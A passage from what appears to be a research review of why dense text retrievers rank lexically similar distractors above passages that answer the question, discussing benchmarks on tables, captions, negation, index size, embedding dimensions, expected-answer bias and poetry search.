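TCR-Bench tests whether a dense retriever detects answerability when topic does not distinguish the candidates, and most of these models did not. It does not test whether lexical overlap beats the answer. Siblings and targets share their subject and most of their headings, so overlap gives a retriever almost no help in choosing between them. BM25 ranked the right table first for only one of the 209 questions and hardly ever found even the right group, presumably because of the rewording.

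### Which changes to a table affect its score

Tian and colleagues then searched inside single tables. Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the right row first for 87.1% of questions when each row had its own vector. When ten rows shared a vector, it ranked the right block first for only 38.7%, although there were about a tenth as many candidates. Evidently the encoder can represent one row well, and combining rows causes the loss.

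Two further experiments suggest that dilution is only part of the problem. In the first, they cut every table to as little as a sixteenth of its rows, keeping those that held the answer. Qwen3-Embedding-4B then ranked the right table first 25.4% of the time, up from 17.2%, and none of the three models tested exceeded 26%. In the second, they stored one vector per row and scored each table by its best row. Qwen3-Embedding-8B then ranked the right table first 28.2% of the time, up from 18.2%, and 40.7% of the time when it had found the right group. Late interaction did no better than the dense models.

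Tian and colleagues also tested whether the amount of text matters more than its usefulness. They turned every row into a sentence, with either all its columns or just enough to identify the row in question. With the shorter sentences, Qwen3-Embedding-4B put the right table in the first five for 70.3% of questions, down from 80.0%. The extra text helped the model find the subject but made no clear difference to choosing the table. With the shorter sentences, its success at finding the right group fell from 98.7% to 86.5%, while its success within the group went from 23.5% to 26.1%. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Tian and colleagues draw, which is that retrievers favour the volume of related content over sufficiency.

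The evidence on binding, meaning which value sits in which row and column, is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Tian and colleagues labelled every cell with its row number, then shuffled the values within each column so that values from the same row were no longer together. Qwen3-Embedding-4B found the right table for 44.3% of questions with the original tables, 37.1% with the labels and 31.4% after shuffling. These scores are all multiples of 1/70, so the subset probably has 70 questions, and the model missed about four more of them after shuffling than with the labels alone.

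In a more telling comparison, they paired tables with copies that differed in one respect, so random ranking would score 50%. When the copy had different values in the cells that the answer depends on, Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the original higher in 57.8% of the cases in which either table came first. When the copy had the same values but a meaningless name for a relevant column, the figure was 81.0%. Changing a heading therefore affected the ranking more than changing the facts beneath it. Part of this may be due to position, since headings come at the start of a table, and moving the relevant row to the top also made the model rank a table higher.

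### Naturally occurring tables and the answers they produce

Siblings made by deleting rows might be harder to tell apart than any tables in a real archive, so Tian and colleagues also collected 217 operational tables that an industry partner had already divided by period or department. The partner's staff wrote 77 questions. jina-embeddings-v4 ranked a table from the right group first for 94.8% of the questions and the right table first for 14.3%. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the figures were 90.9% and 3.9%. The groups are larger here, and picking at random from the right group would succeed 4.7% of the time, so the Jina model found the right table about three times as often as chance would, and the Qwen model did no better than chance. The data are private, so others cannot repeat this part.

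The ranking errors also made the answers worse. A language model given the right table scored an F1 of 0.755, on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares its answers with the correct ones. It scored 0.014 with no table, 0.139 with the top-ranked table from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and 0.330 with the top five. The right table was among those five for 66.5% of questions, so the F1 would have been about 0.50 if the model had used the right table as well as it did when given that table alone. Adding more results therefore recovers only part of the loss. The sibling tables retrieved with the right one seem to mislead the model, though the longer input may also be a cause.

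### Short texts with the same problem

If dilution were the whole explanation, dense retrievers would handle very short passages well. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* tested this with CapRetrieval, which has 404 short queries, such as "purple flower", and 3,024 image captions averaging 31 tokens. Its annotators judged every pair of query and caption, so unlabelled correct answers cannot distort the scores as they can on MS MARCO.

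The models did fairly well overall, with nDCG@10 between 76 and 87 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for BM25 and 97.8 for people on a sample. Model size was a poor guide to quality. In one family, the 0.1-billion-parameter version scored 79.7, the 1.5-billion version 77.4 and the 7-billion version 86.6.

Some of the errors are lexical traps, in which the retrieved caption matches part of the query but lacks the thing that was asked for. "Purple flower" retrieved captions about purple butterflies, and "shopping cart screenshot" retrieved a screenshot of a ride-hailing app. With 31 tokens there is little other text to dilute the answer, so these errors suggest a problem with how encoders combine words rather than with how much they have to store.

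Training could fix much of this, but it lowered scores on other data. The researchers fine-tuned a 0.1-billion-parameter model on keywords and summaries that a language model generated for similar captions, and its score rose from 78.9 to 91.8, above that of the 7-billion-parameter model. The same training lowered its scores on a set of product titles from 64.6 to 60.2 and on a set of video titles from 69.9 to 65.2. When a query named the second season of the Chinese edition of the television series *Alone*, a model trained on keywords gave too much weight to "Season 2" and "Chinese" and too little to the name of the series. The researchers call this a granularity dilemma and suspect that the generated keywords didn't show which words matter most. That explanation concerns the training data and doesn't require a limit on what a vector can hold.

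Negation is a harder case, because one word can turn an answer into its opposite. A passage saying that a treatment does not cause a side effect shares nearly every word with one saying that it does, so it can be a lexical distractor for a question that the other passage answers. *NevIR* (2023) tested retrieval models on documents that differ by a negation. Cross-encoders did slightly better than random ranking, and dense, learned word-matching and late-interaction models all did worse. Adding negation to the training data improved performance significantly, but not to human level.

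van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiments with newer models and added ExcluIR, a set of queries that ask for something while excluding something else. Only cross-encoders and language models that rank a whole list of passages at once did reasonably well on both sets. These results count against a purely single-vector explanation, since late-interaction models keep a vector for every token and failed as well. What the failing designs have in common is that they encode the passage without the question.

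### Wrong results in larger collections

A larger collection gives every question more chances to land near a wrong passage. In *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, Reimers and Gurevych (2020) start from this observation. If each wrong passage independently has a probability $P$ of outscoring the right one, the chance that at least one of $n-1$ wrong passages does so is

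$$1-(1-P)^{\,n-1}$$

If $P$ is one in ten million, this is about 1% for 100,000 passages and 88% for 21 million. They also prove that $P$ grows as the number of dimensions falls, for vectors spread evenly in all directions.

Their experiments on MS MARCO support the first point more strongly than the second. They began with an index of only the 7,433 relevant passages and added random ones until it held all 8.8 million. A dense retriever with 768-dimensional vectors, trained with one hard negative per question, had an MRR@10 of 91.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100) at 10,000 passages and 28.6 with the full index. BM25 fell from 79.9 to 17.6. Cutting the retriever's vectors to 128 dimensions lowered its full-index score by only 1.2 points, while leaving out the hard negatives lowered it by 11.2, to just below BM25's.

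The drop could partly reflect correct passages that were not labeled as correct, so Reimers and Gurevych also filled the index with random strings of letters. BM25 never ranked a random string above the right passage. With 100 million strings, the 768-dimension retriever ranked one above the right passage for 7.0% of questions.

DPR ranked a random paragraph above the right passage for 0.5% of questions when the random paragraphs had random titles, and for 12.1% when they had real Wikipedia titles. The paragraphs with real titles are extreme lexical distractors, since they have a title but no content. The rest of the study is about the size of the collection, not overlap.

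### How many dimensions a search needs

The best-known argument for a structural limit is a theorem about vector size. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a retriever needs if some query must be able to return any set of $k$ documents out of $n$ as its top results. They required every document in the set to score at least $2\gamma$ above every document outside it, with all vectors of length 1. They proved that the number of dimensions $d$ must then satisfy

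$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. The proof compares the query vectors for two different sets. One query must score some document $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above another document $j$, and the other query must do the reverse, so the two query vectors are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes gives the bound.

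With $\gamma=0.1$ and a million documents, a retriever needs at least 12 dimensions to return every pair of documents, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Most embedding models have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions.

The bridge question, however, needs one particular passage to come first. With $k=1$ the left side is $n$, and for DPR's 21 million passages the bound is eight dimensions. A passage that answers fifty questions doesn't raise this number, because all fifty question vectors can lie near the same passage vector. Eight is only a minimum, but Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log n$ is enough to get nearly the largest possible margin. The lower bound therefore restricts searches for large, arbitrary sets of documents but doesn't explain why a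 distractor outranks a single answer.

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, from the theorem. Each of its 50,000 documents lists fewer than 50 things a made-up person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one of them. Each query has two correct documents, drawn from a pool of 46, so the queries cover nearly every possible pair. Large embedding models had trouble putting even 20% of the correct documents in the first 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect.

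A smaller version with the 46 documents rules out vector size as the cause. When the researchers optimised vectors directly, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough to solve it. Real models with up to 4,096 dimensions failed, and the best found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model with all 46 documents in its input, answered every query correctly.

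Dilution and weak word matching, both discussed earlier, explain the failure better. A document listing nearly 50 unrelated likes is an extreme case of dilution. If one like had a cosine of 0.9 with the query, the first formula would give the whole document a score of about 0.13. The queries also depend on matching a specific word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the likes in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and that of a Qwen3 embedding model by 38.9%. LIMIT is therefore mainly evidence that dense retrievers match words too little.

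Some searches seem to need more than one vector. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that LIMIT's theorem leaves open whether one moderately large vector could replace several small ones. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed sets of queries and documents for which single vectors must grow exponentially to rank correctly, while several vectors per document need only polynomial size. On ANDOR, a benchmark they based on this construction, fine-tuning improved single-vector models only marginally and multi-vector models substantially. This is a true capacity limit, but it doesn't involve distractors that repeat a question's words.

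Practical tests of vector size also show that extra dimensions soon add little. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained 13 encoders with vectors up to 16 times their usual size and fitted the loss as $L(D)=A/D^{\alpha}+\delta$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\delta$ is the error that remains however large $D$ becomes. For the largest BERT model on MS MARCO, the fitted loss is 0.144 at 32 dimensions, 0.020 at 256 and 0.018 at 768. But the loss compares each correct passage with 256 random ones, which a retriever can reject by topic, so it would barely change if the retriever got better at rejecting lexical distractors.

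### Whether the right question vector exists

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, distinguished the rankings that a set of passage vectors allows from those a question encoder achieves. They kept the passage vectors fixed and, for each question, used the known correct passages to search directly for a vector that ranks those passages first. They tested 20 datasets, with passage vectors from a small model, DistilBERT, and from Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

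On nearly all the datasets, the vectors they found retrieved at least 95% of the correct passages. The exception was a dataset with a median of 529 correct documents per question. Real question encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% of the correct passages and often retrieved less than 25%, even after fine-tuning.

The high ceiling is expected for a question with a single correct passage. If every vector has length 1, the passage's own vector is a perfect question vector, because its cosine with the passage is 1 and no other passage can score higher. So there is a vector that ranks passage B first for the bridge question. But the encoder has to produce such a vector from the question alone, so B's vector must differ from its neighbours' in a way that the question's words can predict. Two sibling tables 0.1 apart may be separable in principle but differ only in ways that the question's words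 can't predict.

Fine-tuned single-vector encoders can learn their training questions and still do poorly on new ones. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B on BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, and its recall was 98.2% on the training questions but only 24.5% on new ones. On LIMIT, the model learned every training query but scored 6.8% on the held-out queries, although all 46 correct documents had appeared in training. A late-interaction model scored 99.8% on the same held-out queries, probably because it can match the query's words to the document's words.

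They also proved that such learning can be hard for computational reasons. In their constructed task, changing one keyword can completely change which documents are correct, as if "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" had nothing in common. A small neural network can solve the task perfectly, but any learner that uses only averages over the training data, a class that covers gradient descent under certain conditions, needs exponentially many steps to beat random guessing. Ordinary questions are much more regular, since similar wording usually calls for similar passages. The proof shows that there can be a good question encoder that training cannot feasibly find, but not that this is why the encoders failed on BRIGHT.

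## Which signal wins: shared words, shared entities or an expected answer

The four views differ first on what brings a question's vector closer to the wrong passage. In the bridge example, passage A shares words with the question, but those words also name the bridge, so we can't tell from A's high score whether the shared spelling or the shared entity produced it. A third signal, an expected answer, doesn't depend on the question's wording. Facts that the underlying language model learned may already move the question's vector towards a particular answer, raising the score of any passage that mentions it.

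### Reading a vector as a list of words

Ram and colleagues translated DPR's vectors into words. BERT learned language by predicting masked words, and its last layer, the prediction head, converts a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$P(w)=\frac{\exp\big(v_w\cdot g(e)\big)}{\sum_{w'}\exp\big(v_{w'}\cdot g(e)\big)}$$

Here $e$ is the vector, $v_w$ is a fixed vector for token $w$, and $g$ is a small learned transformation. DPR's training starts from BERT but never uses or changes this head. The researchers passed DPR's question and passage vectors through it, and the most probable tokens made sense. For a question about how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, the most probable tokens included "justices" and the correct answer, "nine".

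They then took questions from Natural Questions with their correct passages and listed the tokens each pair shared, leaving out common words. Before retrieval training, 16% of these shared tokens were among the 20 most probable for the question's vector, and 8% were among the 20 most probable for the passage's. After training, these figures rose to 63% and 53%. For 71% of questions, the most probable token for the question's vector appeared in both the question and the passage.

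The passage encoder never processes the question, yet it tends to rank the words that the question will contain above the passage's other words. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.261 for the shared tokens and 0.030 for all the passage's tokens, equivalent to always ranking about 4th and 33rd, respectively. DPR has evidently learned which words in a passage people tend to ask about.

These counts cover only correct passages, so they show what the vectors contain but not why a distractor ranks above the correct passage. An encoder that gives weight to "Tacoma" in passage B would presumably do the same in passage A.

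An intervention gives better evidence that the words affect the ranking. Ram and colleagues found that DPR tended to miss a passage when its vector, or the question's, ranked some of the shared tokens low, a failure they call "token amnesia". For "Where was Michael Jack born?", the token "michael" ranked low for the correct passage even though it was in the passage's title. They computed a vector for each token that makes the head predict that token, and added to each text's vector a sum of the vectors for its tokens, weighted towards rare ones. DPR's top-20 accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 49.7% to 65.4% without retraining. On the development set, the weighted version reached 65.2%, while giving every token equal weight reached only 57.7%. DPR's vectors had therefore lost information about rare words, and restoring it changed which passages DPR found.

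Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, applied the method to eight embedding models built from large language models. In all eight, a text's vector aligned with key words in the text. For "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the top tokens included "disease" and "birds". But many models with fewer than a billion parameters, including Contriever and E5, didn't show this pattern, so Ram and colleagues' result doesn't extend to every dense retriever.

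Nie and colleagues also replaced each document's vector with a list of its 1,000 to 3,000 highest-scoring tokens. Matching these lists against an expanded list of the question's words kept about 80% of the original retrieval score. This is only limited evidence for word matching because many of the listed tokens don't occur in the text, and a list of up to 3,000 weights is not much smaller than the 4,096 numbers it replaces.

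One of their examples shows that the key words can change. Without an instruction, the model LLM2Vec gave "I really enjoyed the movie last night" a similarity of 0.821 to a sentence about not enjoying the movie and 0.718 to one about having a great time at a film. The vectors pointed to words like "movie" and "cinema". With an instruction to classify emotions, they pointed to "joy" or "sad", and the first similarity fell to 0.814 while the second rose to 0.829. The texts were the same in both cases, so a retriever's preference for shared subject words is not entirely fixed.

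### Changing one word of a sentence

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, set shared words against meaning directly. Each of their tests has three sentences: an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $d$ that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. A model succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest pair:

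$$\mathrm{dist}(a,p)<\min\{\mathrm{dist}(a,d),\ \mathrm{dist}(p,d)\}$$

With random distances, the success rate would be one third. The test covered the output of every layer of several Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 language models and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B.

The distractors came from two datasets. In CounterFact, a collection of short factual prompts, the distractor is about a different entity from the anchor. For example, the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from" has the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". The embedding models separated the paraphrases from the distractors almost perfectly.

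The other dataset was harder. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,757 sets of image captions. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and two people corrected them. The distractors change an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two of them.

| Change | Anchor | How the paraphrase differs | How the distractor differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" | It begins "Individuals are positioned close to" and then continues as before | It has "closed" in place of "open" |
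| Relation | "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" | It becomes "The building contains the parked motorcycle" | It has "outside" in place of "inside" |

Dumpala and colleagues had already found that text-only models tend to choose the caption with more shared words over the one with the same meaning. Rizwan and colleagues found that the embedding models did best when the main object changed and did poorly when only an attribute or relation changed.

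For the bridge question, this pattern would mean that a good embedding model can reject a passage about a different bridge but has trouble rejecting one, like Passage A, that gives a different fact about the right bridge from the one asked for. Even rejecting passages about other bridges is harder in a corpus of 21 million passages, where thousands of similar names compete with the right one, than in CounterFact, where the paraphrase competes with a single distractor.

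The CounterFact result doesn't show that identity matters more than spelling. In the published example, the paraphrase shares three words with the anchor ("Justin", "Fleming" and "was") and the distractor shares two, so counting shared words would also pick the paraphrase. ColDeR's literal-name tests, which kept the entity and changed its spelling, showed that spelling has an effect by itself. In the motorcycle example, the distractor repeats all but one of the anchor's words, while the paraphrase repeats only three and changes the sentence structure. Failures on the captions could therefore come from shared words, shared word order or both.

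Another problem is that Rizwan and colleagues define lexical influence as failure on this test, but a model that represents meaning badly would fail it even if it ignored the words. Success dipped at 40% to 60% of the models' depth. At about the same depth, a simple classifier trained to recover each token from the model's internal state did worst, and scores on several kinds of embedding task were lowest. Failures in these middle layers may therefore reflect generally poor representations. The last few layers are more informative, because embedding quality peaks there and the embedding models still failed on attributes and relations.

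### Whether pretraining is the source

Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the dependence on shared words comes mostly from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text, because names and striking attributes help it do so. The ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of the language models performed almost identically up to the middle layers, and neither instruction tuning nor embedding training removed the failures on the captions.

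That fits their explanation, but it also fits the training view. Embedding training made the models almost perfect at separating entities, so it can change what the vectors respond to. It may not have done the same for attributes and relations because few of its negatives differed from the right answer only in those respects. Rizwan and colleagues did not compare models with different pretraining or add such negatives, either of which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

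In DPR, the increase from 16% to 63% in Ram and colleagues' counts happened during retrieval training, so pretraining alone didn't make shared words dominant. But Nie and colleagues argue that in larger models the information was already present before retrieval training. The original language models' vectors mostly pointed to tokens such as "and" and "the". Adjusting the single direction along which the vectors differ most uncovered meaningful words but didn't make the models good retrievers.

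Factual knowledge seems to depend more on pretraining. Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval: Is it Retrieving?*, conclude that DPR's training changes how the model stores knowledge but probably not how much it has, and that this limits what DPR can retrieve. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), which tried to reproduce that work, found that the pattern depends on the model. In retrievers built from text-generating models such as Llama, retrieval training improved accuracy in the deeper layers by 18% to 22%. DPR's passage encoder was worse than both its question encoder and the original BERT at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. This agrees with Sciavolino and colleagues, who got most of their improvement on birthplace questions by retraining the passage encoder.

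### Passages that name the expected answer

If a retriever inherits facts from its language model, those facts could affect which passages it returns. Avigad and colleagues call this search-by-answer bias. They tested it with facts from LAMA/TREx, a dataset of subject–relation–object triples. For the question "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", the recorded answer is India and the alternative is Bulgaria. They drew each alternative from the other answers recorded for the same relation, choosing common ones more often.

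They first measured how strongly each model expects the recorded answer, using a prompt that contains neither candidate, such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" followed by a masked word. No retrieval takes place at this step. The measure is

$$x=\log p(\text{recorded answer})-\log p(\text{alternative})$$

The probabilities come from the retrieval-trained model combined with the original language model's prediction head. If a model gave India a probability of 0.30 and Bulgaria 0.001, $x$ would be about 5.7. For BERT-style models, the prediction is taken at the masked word, not from the pooled vector, so the measure can work for Contriever and E5 even though Nie and colleagues couldn't read key words from those models' pooled vectors.

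The retrievers then scored two pairs of one-sentence passages. The first pair, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", differs only in the answer. A retriever that matched only the subject and relation would have no consistent preference, so it would choose the India passage about half the time. The second pair combines the same Bulgaria passage with "Mukul Roy died in India", which contains the expected answer but states the wrong relation. A retriever that followed the relation would always choose the Bulgaria passage.

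The table gives the correlation between $x$ and the difference in retrieval score, and the percentage of cases in which the retriever gave the higher score to the passage with the expected answer. Each row covers 1,000 examples.

| Retriever | Correlation, same relation | Preferred, same relation | Correlation, wrong relation | Preferred, wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
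| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

All sixteen correlations are positive, but they are moderate at best. $x$ accounts for 4% to 27% of the variation in score differences when the relation is the same and 2% to 9% when it is wrong (the squared correlations). The preference rates are more striking, especially for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which scored the passage with the wrong relation higher in nearly two thirds of cases.

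The correlations mostly hold within single relations, so they are not just an effect of mixing different kinds of question. Avigad and colleagues tested each relation for which a retriever had at least 30 examples, and 84 of 91 correlations were positive for the first pair and 75 of 91 for the second. All the correlations also stayed positive when they recalculated $x$ with the original language models, before any retrieval training. For E5-large, this raised the correlation with the same relation from 0.45 to 0.60. The expectations therefore predate retrieval training, which makes this the best evidence that pretraining is the source of a retrieval bias.

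### What the expected-answer test leaves out

Avigad and colleagues kept only examples in which both answers were single tokens and the model already gave the recorded answer the higher probability. The second condition removed from 16% of the candidates for Qwen3-Embedding-8B to 41% for Contriever. The preference rates cover only the remaining examples, so they don't estimate how often the bias affects ordinary questions.

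The excluded cases would also have made a good test. If a model gives Bulgaria the higher probability and expectation drives the retrieval score, the retriever should tend to prefer the Bulgaria passage, even though the recorded answer is India. In the examples that were kept, the expected answer is always the recorded one, so it is hard to separate the effect of expectation from anything else that ties the answer to the subject. For instance, "Mukul Roy" is a common kind of name in India, so its vector might lie near "India" even if the model had no information about this person's citizenship.

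The wrong-relation figures depend heavily on which relation replaced the right one. When the question asked for something's country, the replacement could be a sentence about where it was founded, which is good evidence about the country. Qwen3-Embedding-8B preferred the replacement in 97.7% of those cases. It preferred the replacement in 41.1% of cases when the question asked for a place of birth and the replacement gave something else, such as the place of death, and it never did for questions about diplomatic relations. The average of 65.0% therefore mixes serious errors with near-answers, though 41.1% is still high, because a place of death doesn't answer a question about a place of birth.

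Avigad and colleagues also tested natural passages, using QAMPARI, a dataset whose questions have several correct answers. They compared correct answers that each model already ranked among its top five predictions with correct answers that it ranked below 20th. Every retriever ranked passages supporting the familiar, top-five answers higher. Both sets of answers are correct, so truth can't explain the difference, but the familiar answers may have more, or clearer, passages about them in the collection.

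An expected answer can also help a retriever avoid a lexical trap. If a model associates the Tacoma Narrows collapse with wind, this would raise the score of passage B, which mentions wind, but not passage A's. A bias toward the expected answer does harm when that answer is out of date or only one of several, or when the collection concerns private matters that pretraining did not cover. Avigad and colleagues point out that retrieval is least necessary when the bias helps.

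### Poems that readers half remember

*What the Query Remembers* (Zouak, Mani and colleagues, 2026) studies shared wording in Classical Arabic poetry. Poems often use images instead of naming their subject, so a description of a poem may share almost no words with it. The paper compares BM25 with nine dense encoders on two collections. For the first, the researchers wrote 244 queries as someone who half remembers a poem might, and about a third of these quote at least three consecutive words from the poem. For the second, they wrote 258 abstract descriptions, which rarely quote anything.

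BM25 had the highest Recall@5 on the first collection, 0.746 against 0.717 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, though the gap could be due to chance. On the second, BM25 scored 0.392 and the Qwen model 0.748. To find out whether the wording of the queries was responsible, the researchers edited those for the first collection, adding half a verse of the target poem to each query without a quotation and rewriting the quoted words in 79 queries that had one.

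| System | Recall@5, quoting queries | Recall@5, other queries | Change after adding an opening half-verse | Change after rewriting the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.000 | 0.622 | +0.378 | −0.354 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.863 | 0.646 | +0.232 | −0.190 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.700 | 0.476 | +0.329 | −0.228 |
| gte | 0.775 | 0.457 | +0.384 | −0.380 |

Dense encoders therefore respond to exact wording too, and one of them, gte, lost more than BM25 when the queries were rewritten without the quotation. Rewriting tests the effect of wording better than adding a half-verse does, because the rewritten queries kept the same request and about the same length, whereas an added half-verse gives an encoder new meaning as well as new words. The dense encoders gained most from an opening half-verse and least from a closing one, while BM25 gained equally from both.

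In a second analysis, the researchers tested which kind of overlap matters by replacing the verses in the index with short prose explanations written by a language model. This changed how much each query had in common with its poem, which they measured by the share of the query's words found in the text and by the cosine between the query and text vectors. They then correlated the change in each measure with the change in retrieval success. On the second collection, shared words were the better predictor for BM25, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.35 for the cosine. The cosine was the better predictor for all nine dense encoders, with a correlation of 0.32 against 0.17 for shared words in the case of Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

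This finding is weaker than it sounds. Dense encoders rank by cosine, so it is unsurprising that cosines from an embedding model predict their results. The cosines came from gte, one of the nine encoders, although the finding holds without it. More importantly, a high cosine could come from a shared subject, a synonym, or the same words that the other measure counts. The study shows that counting words misses much of what dense encoders respond to, but it doesn't identify what else they respond to. Word overlap still predicted success for all ten systems after the researchers controlled for query length, proper nouns and several other properties.

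### Whether larger models rely on a better signal

On one of their two collections, Zouak and colleagues found that encoders with higher Recall@5 relied less on word overlap. The correlation was −0.73, but it is based on only nine encoders, and they found no such relationship on the other collection.

A ceiling effect may explain part of this. Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 74.8% of the poems before the explanations replaced the verses, so its results had less room to improve than those of the weaker encoders. Its correlation with the cosine measure was also the lowest of the nine, which would be expected if its results varied less.

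Comparing models from one family is a better check, because most other things stay the same. The 8B Qwen model found many more poems than the 0.6B model, but it was no less sensitive to quotation despite being 13 times larger. Both models' Recall@5 was about 0.22 lower on queries that don't quote than on queries that do. Rewriting the quoted words lowered recall slightly less for the larger model, by 0.190 compared with 0.228.

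Avigad and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model may also bring a different problem, a stronger preference for the expected answer even when the relation is wrong. From the 4B to the 8B version of Qwen3-Embedding, that preference rose from 90.9% to 94.6% when the relation was right and from 46.1% to 65.0% when it was wrong. The correlations changed little, from 0.52 to 0.47 with the right relation and from 0.28 to 0.29 with the wrong one. Some of the rise could come from selection, because each model had its own 1,000 examples. The researchers also compared all the retrievers on a fixed set of 200 examples and consider the results consistent with a bias that grows as models acquire more knowledge. But that comparison mixes size with differences in training. E5-large preferred the wrong-relation passage more often than Qwen3-Embedding-4B, in 56.5% of cases, though it is far smaller.

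Larger models retrieve better overall, but the evidence doesn't show that their rankings depend more on what a passage states about the entity. A larger model could rely less on shared words and more on its stored associations, which would help with well-known facts but do little for a company's internal records. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' table tests, where the larger Qwen model was no better at picking the table with the answer.

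### Which signals the experiments separate

Each experiment varies one or two of the signals and leaves others mixed together.

| Experiment | What it isolates | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ram and colleagues, words read from vectors | Which words a vector represents strongly | Whether those words decide between an answer and a distractor |
| Rizwan and colleagues, changed entities | Whether a different name separates two sentences | The entity's identity and the spelling of its name |
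| Rizwan and colleagues, changed attributes and relations | Whether one changed word outweighs a close copy | Shared words and shared sentence structure |
| Avigad and colleagues, changed answers | The effect of the answer word, with subject and relation fixed | Expectation, truth and association with the subject's name |
| Avigad and colleagues, wrong relation | Whether an expected answer can outweigh the relation | How close the two relations are in meaning |
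| Zouak and colleagues, rewritten queries | The effect of exact wording, with the request fixed | Which other similarities the encoders use |

None of these studies compares all three signals directly, so there is no general ranking. Their results do agree that a retriever can fairly easily reject a passage about the wrong entity if the names are familiar, but finds it much harder to reject one that states the wrong relation. Passage A differs from an answer in the relation it states, just as a passage giving a place of birth differs from one giving a place of death.

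The hardest distractor would therefore have all three signals and lack only the relation the question is about. An invented example for the bridge question is "High wind often closes the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to tall vehicles." It repeats the bridge's name, concerns the right entity and contains "wind", a word the model may well expect in the answer, but it doesn't explain the collapse. Passage B does explain the collapse, but it has only the expected word among the three signals. An experiment could test eight versions of such a sentence, one for each combination of the three signals, all the same length and none of them an answer, and measure how much each signal raises the score.

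## Questions whose answer uses different words: causes, explanations and chains of evidence

Passage B ranks below passage A partly because B never names the bridge. Questions differ in how much their answers need to repeat the question's words. Lexical traps should therefore be more common on questions whose answers can easily use different words, even in a collection with no planted distractors.

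A simple model gives the condition. Suppose a passage scores $w$ times the share $o$ of the question's content words that it contains, plus $a$ if it answers the question. The answer-bearing passage then outranks a distractor when

$$a > w\,(o_{\text{distractor}}-o_{\text{answer}})$$

For "When did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge open?", passage A answers the question by giving the opening date, and it contains all four content words if "opened" counts as "open". No distractor can contain more, so even a weak response to the answer is enough to rank A first. The same holds for "When was X born?" and a sentence like "X was born in 1920". For "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?", passage A contains three of the four content words and passage B contains none, so $a$ has to exceed $0.75w$ for B to rank above A.

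Real retrievers respond to much more than the number of shared words, but the prediction is testable. They should do worse on questions that share few words with their answers when other passages in the collection share more words with the question.

### Why-questions

Researchers have treated the search for causes as a separate task since at least 2021, when systems in the CAIR shared task had to find documents about what led to an event. *A Semantic Search Pipeline for Causality-driven Adhoc Information Retrieval* (2025) gives the example "Shashi Tharoor resigned", for which a system has to separate documents on the reasons for the resignation from other documents on the topic.

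Shin, Choi and Hwang (2025), in *Causal Retrieval via Semantic Regularization*, tested dense retrievers on e-CARE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence gives a cause and the other its effect. They trained each retriever on about 12,800 pairs, then used it to search for the effect of a given cause, first among 2,136 sentences and then with 2 million Wikipedia sentences added.

BM25 ranked the correct effect first for only 8.9% of causes in the small pool, so causes and effects apparently share few words. DPR ranked it first for 36.3% and BGE-M3 for 42.2%. Adding the Wikipedia sentences lowered DPR to 16.0% and BGE-M3 to 22.1%.

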